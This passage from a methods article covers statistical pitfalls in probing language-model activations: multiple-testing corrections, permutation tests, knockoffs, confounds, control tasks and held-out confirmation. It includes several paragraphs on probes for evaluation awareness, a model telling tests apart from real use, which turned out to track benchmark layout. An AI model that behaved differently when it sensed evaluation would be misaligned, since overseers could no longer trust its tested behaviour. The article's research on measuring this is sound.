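The regression formula doesn't apply to a probe's accuracy or AUC, but researchers could get a similar result by shuffling the labels many times and running all the gates on each shuffled dataset. They would then compare the real score only with scores from shuffled datasets that passed the earlier gates. If one in twenty passes, they need 20,000 shuffles to keep 1,000. Shuffling destroys any link between the labels and the text, so it can't produce null tasks that beat chance through their wording alone.

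### Repeating the whole search on shuffled labels

A permutation test can also correct for the choice of layer. The method, developed by Westfall and Young, has four steps:

1. Score the probe at every layer and record the highest score.
2. Shuffle the labels, using the same shuffle at every layer, and repeat the whole search.
3. Record the highest score from the shuffled search, which may come from a different layer.
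4. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of all searches, including the real one, whose highest score is at least as high as the real one.

Unlike Bonferroni, the permutation test takes account of the correlations between layers, because shuffling preserves them. Suppose a null task has 12 layers whose test statistics have pairwise correlations of 0.9. Bonferroni requires a p-value of 0.0042 at the best layer, but a cutoff of about 0.018 is enough to keep the error rate at 5%, because the layers mostly pass or fail together. The permutation test finds this cutoff without estimating the correlations. For a search over several tasks, researchers can record the smallest p-value instead of the highest score, so that tasks of different sizes are comparable. If the tasks are independent, this gains little over Bonferroni.

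Correcting for more tasks requires more shuffles. With 20 shuffles, as in the gate that Ghosh and colleagues used, even the lowest possible p-value can't pass a Bonferroni correction for two tasks. With 200 shuffles, a result can pass a correction for at most ten tasks. A pool of 40 tasks needs at least 799 shuffles.

In *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?*, Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad (2026) used this kind of test to check whether the activations of five language models, with 7 to 31 billion parameters, distinguish knowledge tasks from reasoning tasks. They took 16 subjects from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and labeled eight as knowledge tasks (such as anatomy and prehistory) and eight as reasoning tasks (such as formal logic and statistics). For each model, they searched every layer, and three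 kinds of activation within it, for the place where the two groups' average activations were furthest apart relative to their spread. They then trained a probe there.

Because the label belongs to the subject and not to the question, they tested the probe only on subjects it hadn't seen in training, and they shuffled the labels of whole subjects. They ran all 12,870 ways to divide 16 subjects into two groups of eight, choosing the best place again each time. With the real labels, the probes' macro-F1 scores (a balanced measure of accuracy, with 0.5 for guessing) were between 0.78 and 0.81. The p-value was 0.0042 or lower in all five models, below the threshold of 0.01 they had set beforehand.

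They then removed from the activations whatever they could predict linearly from 64 features of the prompt's text. The scores fell by 11 to 19 points, and the p-values rose to between 0.012 and 0.066, so no model reached 0.01. Four of the five models still had p-values below 0.05, but none did after Holm's correction for five tests.

The signal may still be present, because with 16 subjects as the units, the adjusted test could easily have missed a moderate difference. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad checked what the test could detect by adding artificial signals to one model's activations. The test detected none of ten signals that separated the groups by two standard deviations, and only five of ten at four standard deviations.

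They also show that shuffling the wrong thing can make a meaningless split look significant. They divided the subjects alphabetically, which should mean nothing to a model. When they let questions from every subject into both the training and test sets and shuffled the labels of single questions, a probe scored 0.80 with a p-value of 0.0001. When they kept subjects whole, it scored 0.57 with a p-value of 0.23. The probe had learned to recognise subjects. Correcting for the number of tests would not have fixed the first p-value, because it was calculated as if the 1,600 questions were independent, when they came from only 16 subjects.

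Exact permutation also can't produce very small p-values when there are few units. In a smaller comparison with ten subjects, the lowest possible p-value was 1/126, or 0.0079. A Benjamini–Hochberg correction over the 96 places in a 32-layer model could then pass a place only if at least 16 places reached that minimum. Taking the maximum over all places avoids this problem because it produces a single p-value.

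### Knockoffs

Some studies instead start with one property and search thousands of features for those that might carry it. The features often come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) used a method called knockoffs to choose among such features.

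A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature. It has the same correlations with the other features as the original, but a computer generates it without looking at the labels, so it can't tell a model anything about them that the originals don't. The researcher trains one classifier on all the originals and copies together, and gives each feature a score

W = |weight of the original| − |weight of its copy|.

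A null feature is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it. The number of features with scores below −t is therefore an estimate of how many null features have scores above t. To control the false discovery rate at q, the method uses the smallest t for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q.

Enkhbayar started with 32,768 features from one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and kept the 512 most active ones. This filter ignored the labels, which recorded whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. Using 4,096 sentences and a false discovery rate of 10%, the method selected the 129 features with W of at least 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 features had W of −0.158 or below.

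The guarantee depends on how accurately the copies imitate the features. Enkhbayar drew the copies from a normal distribution, but features of this kind are zero for most inputs and can't be negative. One of the ten highest-scoring features was active in only about 5% of the sentences. A normally distributed copy imitates such a feature poorly, and a null feature might then score higher than its copy more than half the time. Shuffling the sentiment labels and running the method again would be a useful check, since the method should then select almost nothing.

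Enkhbayar also concludes that the 383 features left out are noise or spurious correlations, which doesn't follow. The method tests whether a feature adds information beyond all the others, so it can reject two informative features because they duplicate each other, and it can also miss weak ones. The selected features' average score was 5.4 times the average size of the rejected features' scores, but much of that gap is inevitable because the method selects features by those scores.

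Knockoffs work better on long lists than on short ones. At a false discovery rate of 10%, the method must select at least ten features or none, even if no copy beats its original. In a pool with only four real tasks, it would usually select none.

### Choosing a method for a short list of tasks

The methods differ both in the error they control and in what someone has to know to use them.

| Method | Error it controls | What the user must know |
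|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni or Holm | Family-wise error rate | How many tests there were |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | False discovery rate, if the tests are independent or suitably correlated | The p-values of all the tests |
| Independent filter, then a correction | The same rate as the correction used | That the filter is unrelated to the test for null tasks |
| Conditional p-value | Selective error rate of each reported result | The exact rule for passing the gate |
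| Permutation of the maximum | Family-wise error rate over the whole search | Every step of the search, and which units to shuffle |
| Knockoffs | False discovery rate among features for one property | How the features are jointly distributed |

When a paper reports a few tasks by name, readers will probably treat each one as a finding. This is a reason to control the family-wise error rate, and another is that later gates can't raise it. Benjamini–Hochberg is a better choice for an early gate that picks candidates for a new test on other data, where a few false positives only add some extra work.

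For 40 tasks and 12 layers, it would be reasonable to compute one p-value per task with a permutation test on the maximum over layers, then apply Holm's correction across all 40 tasks. This requires at least 40 × 12 × 799 probes, or about 384,000. Fitting them would take a little over four days at the speed Sion reported for small probes on ordinary processors.

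## Can a task pass every gate and still lack the claimed signal?

Corrections for the number of tests guard against tasks that pass by chance. But a task can also pass because its labels correlate with something simpler than the claimed property, such as sentence length, and the probe detects that instead.

Suppose half the sentences in a dataset are long, and the property is present in 60% of the long ones and 40% of the short ones. A probe that detects only length will get 60% right. With 100 test sentences, it passes a gate at 0.05 about 62% of the time. With 1,000, it almost always passes, even at the Bonferroni cutoff of 0.00125 for 40 tasks. The test is correct that the probe beats chance, but it would be an error to conclude that the network represents the property. More data of the same kind makes this error more likely, and a stricter cutoff only raises the amount of data needed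 for it to appear.

### A probe that recognised the layout of exam questions

Several studies have used probes to look for evaluation awareness, a language model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. They typically train a probe to separate benchmark questions from real users' messages. But benchmark questions also have a distinctive layout, often with lettered answers.

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained such a probe on an 8-billion-parameter model. It classified 98.8% of benchmark questions as evaluations and none of the user messages. When another language model rewrote user messages in the layout of a benchmark, the probe classified 94.5% of them as evaluations too. Rewriting the messages in a formal academic tone, without the layout, had almost no effect. The results were similar at every layer tested, so choosing a different layer wouldn't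 have helped. Devbunova had matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and user messages, which removed one possible confound, but they still differed in layout.

When Devbunova trained a new probe on data with both layouts for both kinds of prompt, the error on rewritten messages fell to 7.2%. This shows that a linear probe can separate the two groups without relying on layout, but the new probe may have learned to recognise the sources of the prompts rather than to detect evaluation. One language model wrote all the benchmark-style user messages, and all the conversational test prompts came from one collection of dialogues.

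*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) shows that adding test items can do little to help. Noël examined a related method, which takes the average difference in activations between prompts that announce a test and prompts that don't, then scores each model by how well this direction separates other prompts. Noël wrote 36 pairs of wordings for the two kinds of prompt and tried them on four models of different sizes. Depending on the wording, the correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94.

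Noël also estimated how reliably the scores distinguish the models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The reliability was 0.018 with one wording and one sample of items. Adding unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, but adding unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.54. These figures are rough because they come from only four models, and two other model families gave different values. But in all three families, changing the wording altered the comparison between models more than changing the items did.

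Dates can cause the same problem. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) considers a probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly. If the dataset mixes easy questions about the period covered by the training data with questions about later events, the model mostly gets the first group right and the second wrong. A probe could then do well by detecting that a question mentions 2025. The paper's remedy is to add obscure questions about the earlier period, which the model often gets wrong, and to test the probe on that period alone.

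### What a comparison can rule out

A gate can compare the probe's score with several kinds of null result. The table lists them roughly from least to most strict, but a task can pass a comparison near the bottom and fail one near the top.

| Comparison | What a pass rules out | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Luck | Any feature that goes with the labels |
| Labels shuffled within matched groups | Luck and the matched feature | Features that differ within the groups |
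| Control task | A probe that merely memorises labels | A surface feature that predicts the real labels |
| Surface-feature baseline | The features in the baseline | Surface features missing from it |
| Untrained network | Information that is just as easy to read before training | Other features that training makes easier to read |

Shuffling all the labels also breaks their link with sentence length. The length probe in the earlier example then gets about 50% on the shuffled labels, so its real score of 60% looks significant. If researchers instead shuffle the labels separately within the long and short sentences, the link with length remains. The length probe then gets about 60% on the shuffled labels too, and its real score no longer looks significant.

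In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) shuffled labels within groups this way. They had two language models reason step by step and saved the activations at each token. They then inserted each token's activations into a run in which the model had to answer the same question immediately, and recorded whether it answered correctly. For each of 25 tasks, they trained a probe to predict this outcome from the activations.

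Activations from early in the reasoning led to correct answers more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. Probes trained on the shuffled labels had an average AUC of 0.55 for one model and 0.53 for the other, compared with 0.84 and 0.80 for the real probes. All 50 real probes beat their controls, so using a stricter null doesn't necessarily eliminate most candidates.

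The weakest of the 50 had an AUC of 0.52, and its score varied by about 0.05 between parts of the data, so its small lead means little. The shuffle also controlled only for position, so a probe that recognised easy questions would still beat it.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe with enough capacity can learn a task by itself, using the activations only to tell words apart. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built a control task for part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. The network can't have learned these tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control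 task.

They tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so its extra 0.1 points on the real task may come from memorisation. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points, with 97.2% accuracy on the real tags.

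Selectivity is useful for choosing a probe, but it doesn't generally detect a confounded task. The length probe gets 60% on the real labels and about 50% on random ones, so its selectivity is positive. To detect a suspected confound, the control labels have to preserve it. Mehrafarin and Konstas also tried a control that gave every activation at a given position the same random label, so a probe could learn the label from position alone. Their weakest probe scored 0.02 below this control, although it had beaten the other control.

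Other researchers have questioned how to interpret control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one tag in a control task, which makes the control an unnatural task that favours pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.5% on the control task. That score would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested it was the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that accuracy on a control task comes from the probe alone.

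*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) used selectivity as a gate. The study concerns function vectors, directions that make a language model perform a task when added to its activations. Before adding the vectors, Nadaf tested whether probes could read the answers to 12 tasks from the activations of six models. A probe's answer counted as correct if the right word was among its ten highest-ranked.

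One task was to name an object's colour. The real probes scored between 0.82 and 0.88 in the six models. Control probes, trained after Nadaf had randomly reassigned the colours, scored between 0.88 and 0.99, and each scored higher than the real probe for the same model. The gate required the real probe to score at least 0.05 higher than its control, so all six real probes failed.

The dataset has only about eight colours, so a probe can put all the common ones in its top ten and usually be right without using information about the object. The control probes couldn't succeed by memorising objects, because the test objects were new to them, so their scores show how far a probe can get on colour frequency alone. Their lead is probably not meaningful in itself, since it amounts to one or two of about 17 test objects.

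A task in which the probe had to name a word's category also passed the same gate. In the six models, the real probes scored 0.44 to 0.94 and the controls scored 0.17 to 0.22. Nadaf compared the two at the layer where the real probe scored highest, which gives the real probe a slight advantage, but not enough to explain gaps of 0.26 to 0.77.

### Baselines that see only the text

The text-only baselines described earlier are the natural check for a confound in the wording. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* gives its baseline only the year, subject, length and keywords of a question, and counts the probe's lead over that baseline only if it is larger than the variation between parts of the data.

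A probe's lead over text classifiers is most informative on items with misleading surface cues. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to predict which capabilities a request calls for, such as whether it requires an action in the outside world. On ordinary requests, a probe on an 8-billion-parameter model got all the labels right 94.0% of the time, compared with 86.0% for the best text classifier. On 220 requests with deceptive wording, the figures were 60.5% and 38.6%. The probe's lead grew from 8 to 22 points, which is good evidence that the probe detects more than the text classifiers do. But its own accuracy fell by a third, so it probably relied partly on the same cues.

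Noël tested how well wording alone predicts the labels in a dataset that several studies of evaluation awareness have used. A classifier given only which words each prompt contained reached an AUC of 0.993. Length alone gave 0.595, so a baseline that included only length would have missed most of the confound.

Noël also made directions that carried no information about evaluation. The original direction was an average of differences between paired prompts, and Noël randomly reversed the sign of each difference before averaging. Across four models and two ways of formatting the prompts, the resulting directions reached 70% to 116% of an earlier study's published scores. They scored this high because the earlier study used the best of many layers and counted separation regardless of which group scored higher, and the two groups of prompts were easy to separate by wording.

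Whether a probe beats a text baseline also depends on how good the baseline is. A network computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain any information about the text that isn't already in it. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, an article about Hewitt and Liang's work, compares this to training a classifier to recognise objects in a camera's photographs, which doesn't mean the camera has learned to recognise objects.

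### The dead salmon and the untrained network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because the analysis didn't correct for the number of places tested.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) does something similar with a BERT model with random weights. The paper runs 300 sentences from film reviews through the model and averages the activations over each sentence. The paper then measures how the main directions of variation at each layer correlate with whether the review is positive. Some correlations have p-values below 0.05, and a probe on the activations predicts the sentiment better than chance.

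The paper calls the weak correlations the easy case because a correction for multiple tests would remove them. The harder cases are effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than those in a random network. Even a random network gives different words different activations, so a probe can learn that "awful" usually appears in negative reviews. The probe then detects information that is really in the activations but didn't come from training.

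To test for this, the paper keeps the network's design, replaces its weights with random ones 100 times, and trains the same kind of probe on each random network. It then calculates a p-value as in a permutation test, with the random networks in place of the shuffled labels.

The paper applies this test to three tasks. For the sentiment of 1,000 review sentences, every layer of trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was significantly better than the random networks. For part-of-speech tagging, only the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks. The last task was to predict the coordinates of places from their names, using a model with 160 million parameters. For this task, the random networks kept the trained word embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Adding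 random layers on top reduced this to about 38%, and the final layers of the trained model did significantly better than the random layers.

These results depend on which parts of the network are random. Randomizing all the weights tests whether training helped at all, while randomizing everything except the embeddings tests whether the later layers added anything. According to the paper, failing the test doesn't mean the information is absent, since much of it may already be easy to read from the embeddings. For sentiment, the trained network's lead grew in the later layers, so a larger sample might have shown a difference.

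A comparison with a random network can also miss a change in how the network represents a property. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a probe with a hidden layer got 97.1% of part-of-speech tags right on a partly random version of ELMo and 97.0% on the second layer of the trained version. A gate based on this comparison would reject the trained layer. But selectivity was 10.8 points higher on the trained layer, where individual words were harder for probes to identify. This suggests that training made the parts of speech themselves easier to read.

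*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four kinds of failure:

- Estimation error is variation between datasets, random seeds and settings, and includes missing corrections for multiple tests.
- Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the kind under consideration fits the network poorly.
- Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
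- A mismatch between measurement and claim occurs, for example, when researchers show that a probe can read a property and conclude that the network computes it.

The random BERT case involves both estimation error and a mismatch between what was measured and what was claimed. Ordinary statistics can address the error, and comparisons with random networks can address much of the mismatch. The paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest problem, and Devbunova's first probe is a good example. "This is a test" and "this has the layout of a test" predicted the same labels for all the original prompts, so no analysis of those prompts could have distinguished the two explanations, and doing so required prompts for which their predictions differed.

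### Does a strict gate only shorten the list?

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *Unread or Unenforced?* that a plain permutation test admitted 17 of 19 conditions for one safety classifier and 12 of 19 for another, while stricter screens left 3 and 4, respectively. A drop like this doesn't prove that the stricter screens are more accurate.

To find out whether a gate lets such tasks through, researchers need to test it on tasks whose status they know independently of the gate. Suppose they have 20 tasks with real signal and 20 that a probe can solve only through a surface feature. If the gate passes 16 of the real tasks and 1 of the confounded ones, passing it multiplies the odds that a task is real by 16. If it passes 4 of each, the odds stay the same, even though the gate has removed most of the tasks. The researchers should set the gate's threshold on different tasks, because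 otherwise its success on these 40 will partly reflect that tuning.

Confounded cases are easy to make. Researchers can assign labels at random, giving long sentences a 60% chance of a positive label and short ones a 40% chance, so that length is the only signal. Cases with real signal are harder to find, but researchers can add an artificial signal to the activations, as Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad did.

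A model's own behaviour can also show whether the signal is present. After Nadaf added function vectors, the six models named the right colour for 48% to 90% of objects. The method used the same vector for every object, so the information about each object's colour must have come from the model. Yet the selectivity gate rejected object colour in all six. Nadaf takes this as strong evidence that steering can work where no decoder can read the answer. That may be true, since the colour might become readable only in later processing, but the scoring rule also made the signal hard to detect, because a probe that ignored the object could already get most of the answers right. Counting only the top-ranked colour would have been better.

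## What does confirmation on held-out data settle?

A confirmation set is data the researchers didn't use to make any choice, and they use it only once, to test the tasks that survived. Unlike the corrections described so far, it doesn't require knowing details of the search, such as how many tasks the researchers tried or what rule they used to pick survivors. A pass is good evidence that a survivor's score wasn't luck. It doesn't show that the probe detects the claimed property, because new items from the same dataset usually share its confounds.

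### Why ordinary p-values work again

A null task that survives several gates has been lucky on the discovery data. If the confirmation items are independent of those data, the luck doesn't carry over. The task then has a 1% chance of getting a p-value below 0.01, just as it would if nobody had tested it before, and this is true whether the researchers started with 40 tasks or 4,000. Fithian and colleagues write the condition as

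P(reject | selected) = P(reject),

where both probabilities assume that the null hypothesis is true. The selective error rate is then the same as the ordinary one.

This means it is enough to correct for the survivors alone. In the example of 40 tasks, about five pass the first gate, so Bonferroni gives each a cutoff of 0.05/5 = 0.01. With the discovery p-values, at least one of the 36 null tasks passed that cutoff 30% of the time. With p-values from a confirmation set, this happens at most 5% of the time, because only the null tasks among the five survivors are tested again and can pass by chance.

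Ben, who found a tense signal after testing 40 tasks, could use the same method by testing his probe on 100 new sentences. The severe-testing objection to his search wouldn't apply to the new result.

### Double dipping

In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) use the term "double dipping" for using the same data to select part of a dataset and then to analyse that part. They demonstrated the problem with brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant.

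The analysis first used all the scanning runs to select voxels, the small volumes that a scanner measures, keeping any whose activity differed between two conditions with p < 0.001. A classifier trained on the odd-numbered runs then identified both the kind of object and the judgement in the even-numbered runs with more than 90% accuracy. Kriegeskorte and colleagues got equivalent results when they replaced the brain data with random numbers.

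The test runs had already helped to choose the voxels, so they were not truly separate from the training runs. When Kriegeskorte and colleagues chose the voxels without the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, accuracy for the judgement also fell to chance, while accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75% and remained significant. Double dipping had therefore produced a false effect for the judgement and inflated a real one for the kind of object. A probe researcher would make the same mistake by using the whole dataset to choose neurons before dividing it into training and test sets.

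Correcting the selection step for multiple tests doesn't prevent selection bias. In simulations, Kriegeskorte and colleagues made one brain region equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in condition D. They located the region by comparing A with D, with a proper correction, and then compared A with B on the same data. The true difference between A and B was zero, but the comparison was significant at the 0.05 level in 20 of 100 simulations. Some voxels at the edge were included in the selected region only because noise raised their activity in A.

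Kriegeskorte and colleagues also checked 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. At least 57 of them, or 42%, contained an analysis of this kind. They don't conclude that all 57 papers are wrong, since the distortion may be small or may not affect a paper's main claim.

### How to split and confirm

For a probing study, the procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the data into a discovery set and a confirmation set before training any probe, keeping related items together.
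2. Make every choice on the discovery set, including the tasks, layers, baselines and thresholds.
3. Freeze the trained probe for each survivor, and fix the final test and its cutoff.
4. Score each frozen probe once on the confirmation set.
5. Report the result for every survivor, including those that fail.

Step 2 allows any kind of exploration. Researchers can look at plots, follow hunches and change their minds without affecting the final p-values.

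Step 5 keeps the scores honest, because selection optimism would return if the researchers reported only the survivors that pass.

Data can be "held out" from training without being a confirmation set. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trains probes on medical facts in textbook language and tests them on other styles of writing. For each model and style, the main results use the layer with the highest AUC on the held-out facts, so the same facts are used to choose the layer and to score it. Choosing one layer per model from textbook data alone gave an average gap of 0.160 between textbook language and the other styles, larger than under either rule that used scores from the other styles. Not all of the increase is due to optimism, because a layer that works well for textbook language may really be worse for other styles.

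### What splitting costs

Suppose a task has 400 test items and a true accuracy of 0.58. If the researchers fix all their choices in advance and test 40 tasks on all their items, the Bonferroni cutoff is 0.00125 and the pass mark is 0.576, so the task passes about 57% of the time.

If they split the items instead, they might screen on 200 at a cutoff of 5% and confirm on the other 200 at 1%. The task passes the screen 73% of the time and the confirmation test 47% of the time, so it passes both about 35% of the time. Dividing the items differently doesn't help. The task passes both about 32% of the time with 100 items for screening and 300 for confirmation, and about 20% of the time with 300 for screening and 100 for confirmation.

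Part of the gap exists because the split is stricter. The chance that at least one of 36 null tasks passes both tests is 1.8%, compared with 4.4% for the single test. If the screen is a fixed gate that passes 5% of null tasks, the researchers could confirm at 2.5%, since 40 × 0.05 × 0.025 = 0.05. The real task would then pass both tests 46% of the time, still less than the single test's 57%. If they had explored freely, they couldn't justify the 2.5% cutoff, because nobody would know what share of null tasks their exploration lets through.

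Splitting the data therefore lets researchers explore freely but does not increase power. Exploration can still make up for the lost power if it leads to a better probe. If the researchers use the discovery data to find a layer where the true accuracy is 0.60 instead of 0.58, the task passes both of the original tests about 62% of the time, which is more often than if they had tested the worse layer on all 400 items.

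### Using the discovery data again

A confirmation test does not use a task's discovery score, so it treats a task that scored 0.70 the same as one that barely passed. Two methods recover some of the information in the discovery scores.

Geneticists developed joint analysis for studies that test a huge number of genetic markers on some of their participants and then follow up the promising ones on the rest. According to *Methodological Issues in Multistage Genome-Wide Association Studies* (2010), combining both samples in the final test gives more power than treating the second as an independent replication, because it uses the strength of the first result and not just the fact that the marker passed. The cutoff must still account for all the original tests. In the probing example, researchers would screen the tasks on 200 items and then test those that passed on all 400, with a cutoff of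 0.00125. The task would succeed about 52% of the time, almost as often as with the single test.

Only the surviving tasks need the second 200 items, so with 40 tasks and five survivors, the researchers label about 9,000 items instead of 16,000. However, they must fix the layer and other settings before the screen, or the first half of the combined score will be too high. Joint analysis also leaves no untouched data, so it can't replace a later replication.

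Fithian and colleagues propose data carving, which computes a conditional p-value from the combined data. It compares the task's score on all 400 items only with null datasets whose first 200 items also pass the screen. This uses all the information in the discovery data except that the task passed. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) works through the simplest version, with two measurements and a selection rule that depends only on the first. It notes that carving rejects more often than splitting at the same selective error rate.

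The table compares the methods for the task with a true accuracy of 0.58. The first two rows control the family-wise error rate, and the last two control the selective error rate of each surviving task. Neither standard is stricter in general, but with these cutoffs the last two methods let fewer null tasks through.

| Method | Chance of success | Freedom to explore the first 200 items |
|---|---|---|
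| Test all 40 tasks on 400 items at 0.00125 | 57% | None |
| Screen on 200 items, joint test on 400 at 0.00125 | 52% | None |
| Screen on 200 items, carved test on 400 at 1% | 45% | Only by an exact rule |
| Screen on 200 items, confirm on the other 200 at 1% | 35% | Complete |

Carving is hard to apply to most probing studies because it requires the exact selection rule, and keeping the tasks that looked promising is too vague to count as one. *Flexible Selective Inference with Flow-based Transport Maps* (2025) offers a method for rules that are hard to write as a formula, but it still needs a definite procedure that someone could apply to a dataset. Splitting the data is the only one of these methods that works for researchers who have explored informally.

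A related method suits searches over thousands of features for one property. Barber and Candès (2016), in *A knockoff filter for high-dimensional selective inference*, screen the features on one part of the data and run the knockoff filter on the other, and they give ways to reuse information from the first part to gain power. They point out that if the screen misses an important feature, a correlated one may pass in its place. In a search for where a network stores a property, that correlated feature would be a useful lead, but its selection wouldn't prove that the network uses it.

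### What has to be new

"Confirmed on new data" can mean confirmed on new items, new random seeds, a new model or new tasks, and each supports a different claim.

| What is new | What a pass supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Items | The score wasn't luck with the original items | Confounds throughout the dataset |
| Random seeds | The result doesn't depend on one run of training | Luck with the items |
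| Models | Other networks carry the signal too | Luck or confounds in the items, if they are the same ones |
| Tasks | The claim extends beyond the tasks the researchers picked | Kinds of task outside the pool |

Confirmation needs at least new items for its p-values to be valid. A new seed changes the starting point of training or the order of the data, but a null task that scored well by chance on 200 sentences will often do so again on the same 200. Testing a new model on the same items has a similar weakness, since the same sample can be easy for both models.

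The new items must also be unrelated to the old ones. Otherwise a probe may score well by detecting where an item came from, as it did when the exam subjects were divided alphabetically. In brain imaging, measurements close together in time are related, so Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend assigning whole runs to one set or the other.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), probes predict which of nine sentences the researchers have injected into a model's activations. In one experiment, all trials that share a passage stay in the same part of the data. In another, the training and test sentences come from separate pools, which supports the stronger claim that the probe works on new sentences. The same injection layer and strength also performed best in each of three groups of random seeds. This makes the choice of setting more convincing for that model, but it doesn't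 show that the setting would suit another.

Even if nothing leaks between the two sets, items within the confirmation set can be related. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, calls treating related observations as independent "pseudoreplication". In one issue of *Nature Neuroscience*, 12% of the papers did this and another 36% may have.

Suppose 200 confirmation sentences come from 20 documents, ten from each, and the probe's successes within a document have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of its score is then 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times what it would be for independent sentences. The set carries about as much information as 105 independent sentences, and a test that assumes independence, with a stated cutoff of 1%, passes about 4.6% of null tasks. Researchers can avoid this inflated error rate by treating the document as the unit in the final test.

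### Six legal tasks drawn at random

New items can't show whether a result holds for tasks the researchers didn't pick. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested this in *Confidently Wrong*, a study of legal reasoning. In their system, a language model extracts the facts of a case and a conventional program applies the legal rules. They compared its accuracy with that of language models answering alone.

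Simpson and colleagues started with three tasks from LegalBench, a public collection, which they chose because the tasks combine several conditions and so suit the system. The system beat the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 by as much as 41 percentage points. They then drew six more tasks at random from the 153 they hadn't yet used, and fixed the draw before reading the task descriptions. Most of the six concern a single clause or passage. They summarise the system's advantage on these six tasks as 1 to 3 points over Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7.

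Results on individual tasks ranged from 1.8 points behind to 7.1 points ahead. Pooling the 850 cases in the six tasks gives a lead of 0.9 points over Sonnet and 1.5 over Opus, with p-values of 0.24 and 0.053. On the 99 cases in the three chosen tasks, the leads were 21 points over Sonnet and 8 over Opus. A third model, GPT-5.4, did much worse on most of the random tasks, but largely because of the prompt's format. On one of them, removing the worked examples raised its accuracy from 54% to 93%.

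Luck probably explains little of this drop. Simpson and colleagues had predicted that their system would help less with single-clause questions, so the random tasks mainly show how narrow the advantage is. They don't test the claim that the advantage is large on rules with several conditions. To test that, Simpson and colleagues would need to draw new tasks at random from those with such rules.

The chosen tasks also lacked a clean confirmation set, because Simpson and colleagues used all the test cases while refining the system's instructions and only then set half of them aside for the reported scores. For the random tasks, they split the test cases first and used the held-out half once.

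The study's main conclusion is based on all nine tasks together, where the system beat every model with p ≤ 0.003. Of the 949 cases, 850 come from the random tasks, but most of the lead over Sonnet comes from the chosen ones. The system got 29 more cases right than Sonnet overall, and 21 of those came from the 99 cases in the chosen tasks. Pooling can make a result look as if it rests on random tasks when it depends mainly on selected ones. A probing study that tests its result on three chosen tasks and six random ones should report the two groups separately.

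### How repeated use wears out a confirmation set

Suppose a survivor fails its confirmation test. The researchers look at which items the probe got wrong, switch to another layer and test again on the same items. The new probe then depends on the confirmation data. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) describes a holdout used this way as part of the search. Correcting for two tests isn't enough, because the errors could have led the researchers to many other probes.

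Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show that using the same holdout to select variables and test the resulting classifier can greatly inflate its measured accuracy, even when the holdout is large. They generated 10,000 noise variables and random labels for 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples. They kept the variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard error from zero in each. A classifier that combined 500 of these variables scored over 63% on the same holdout, although no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% on new data.

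The size of the effect follows from the selection rule. The standard error here is 0.01, and a noise variable that passes the rule has an average correlation of about 0.015 with the label in the holdout. Over 500 variables this adds up to 7.6, while the noise in their sum has a standard deviation of √500, or 22.4. The classifier is therefore right with probability Φ(7.6/22.4), or about 63%.

Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout, which limits what researchers can learn from each test. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a classifier's score on the training data with its score on the holdout. If the two differ by less than a threshold (such as 0.04, plus random noise), it returns only the training score. Otherwise, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. In the experiment with pure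 noise, Thresholdout prevented the false result, and its reported accuracy was within about 0.04 of the true accuracy.

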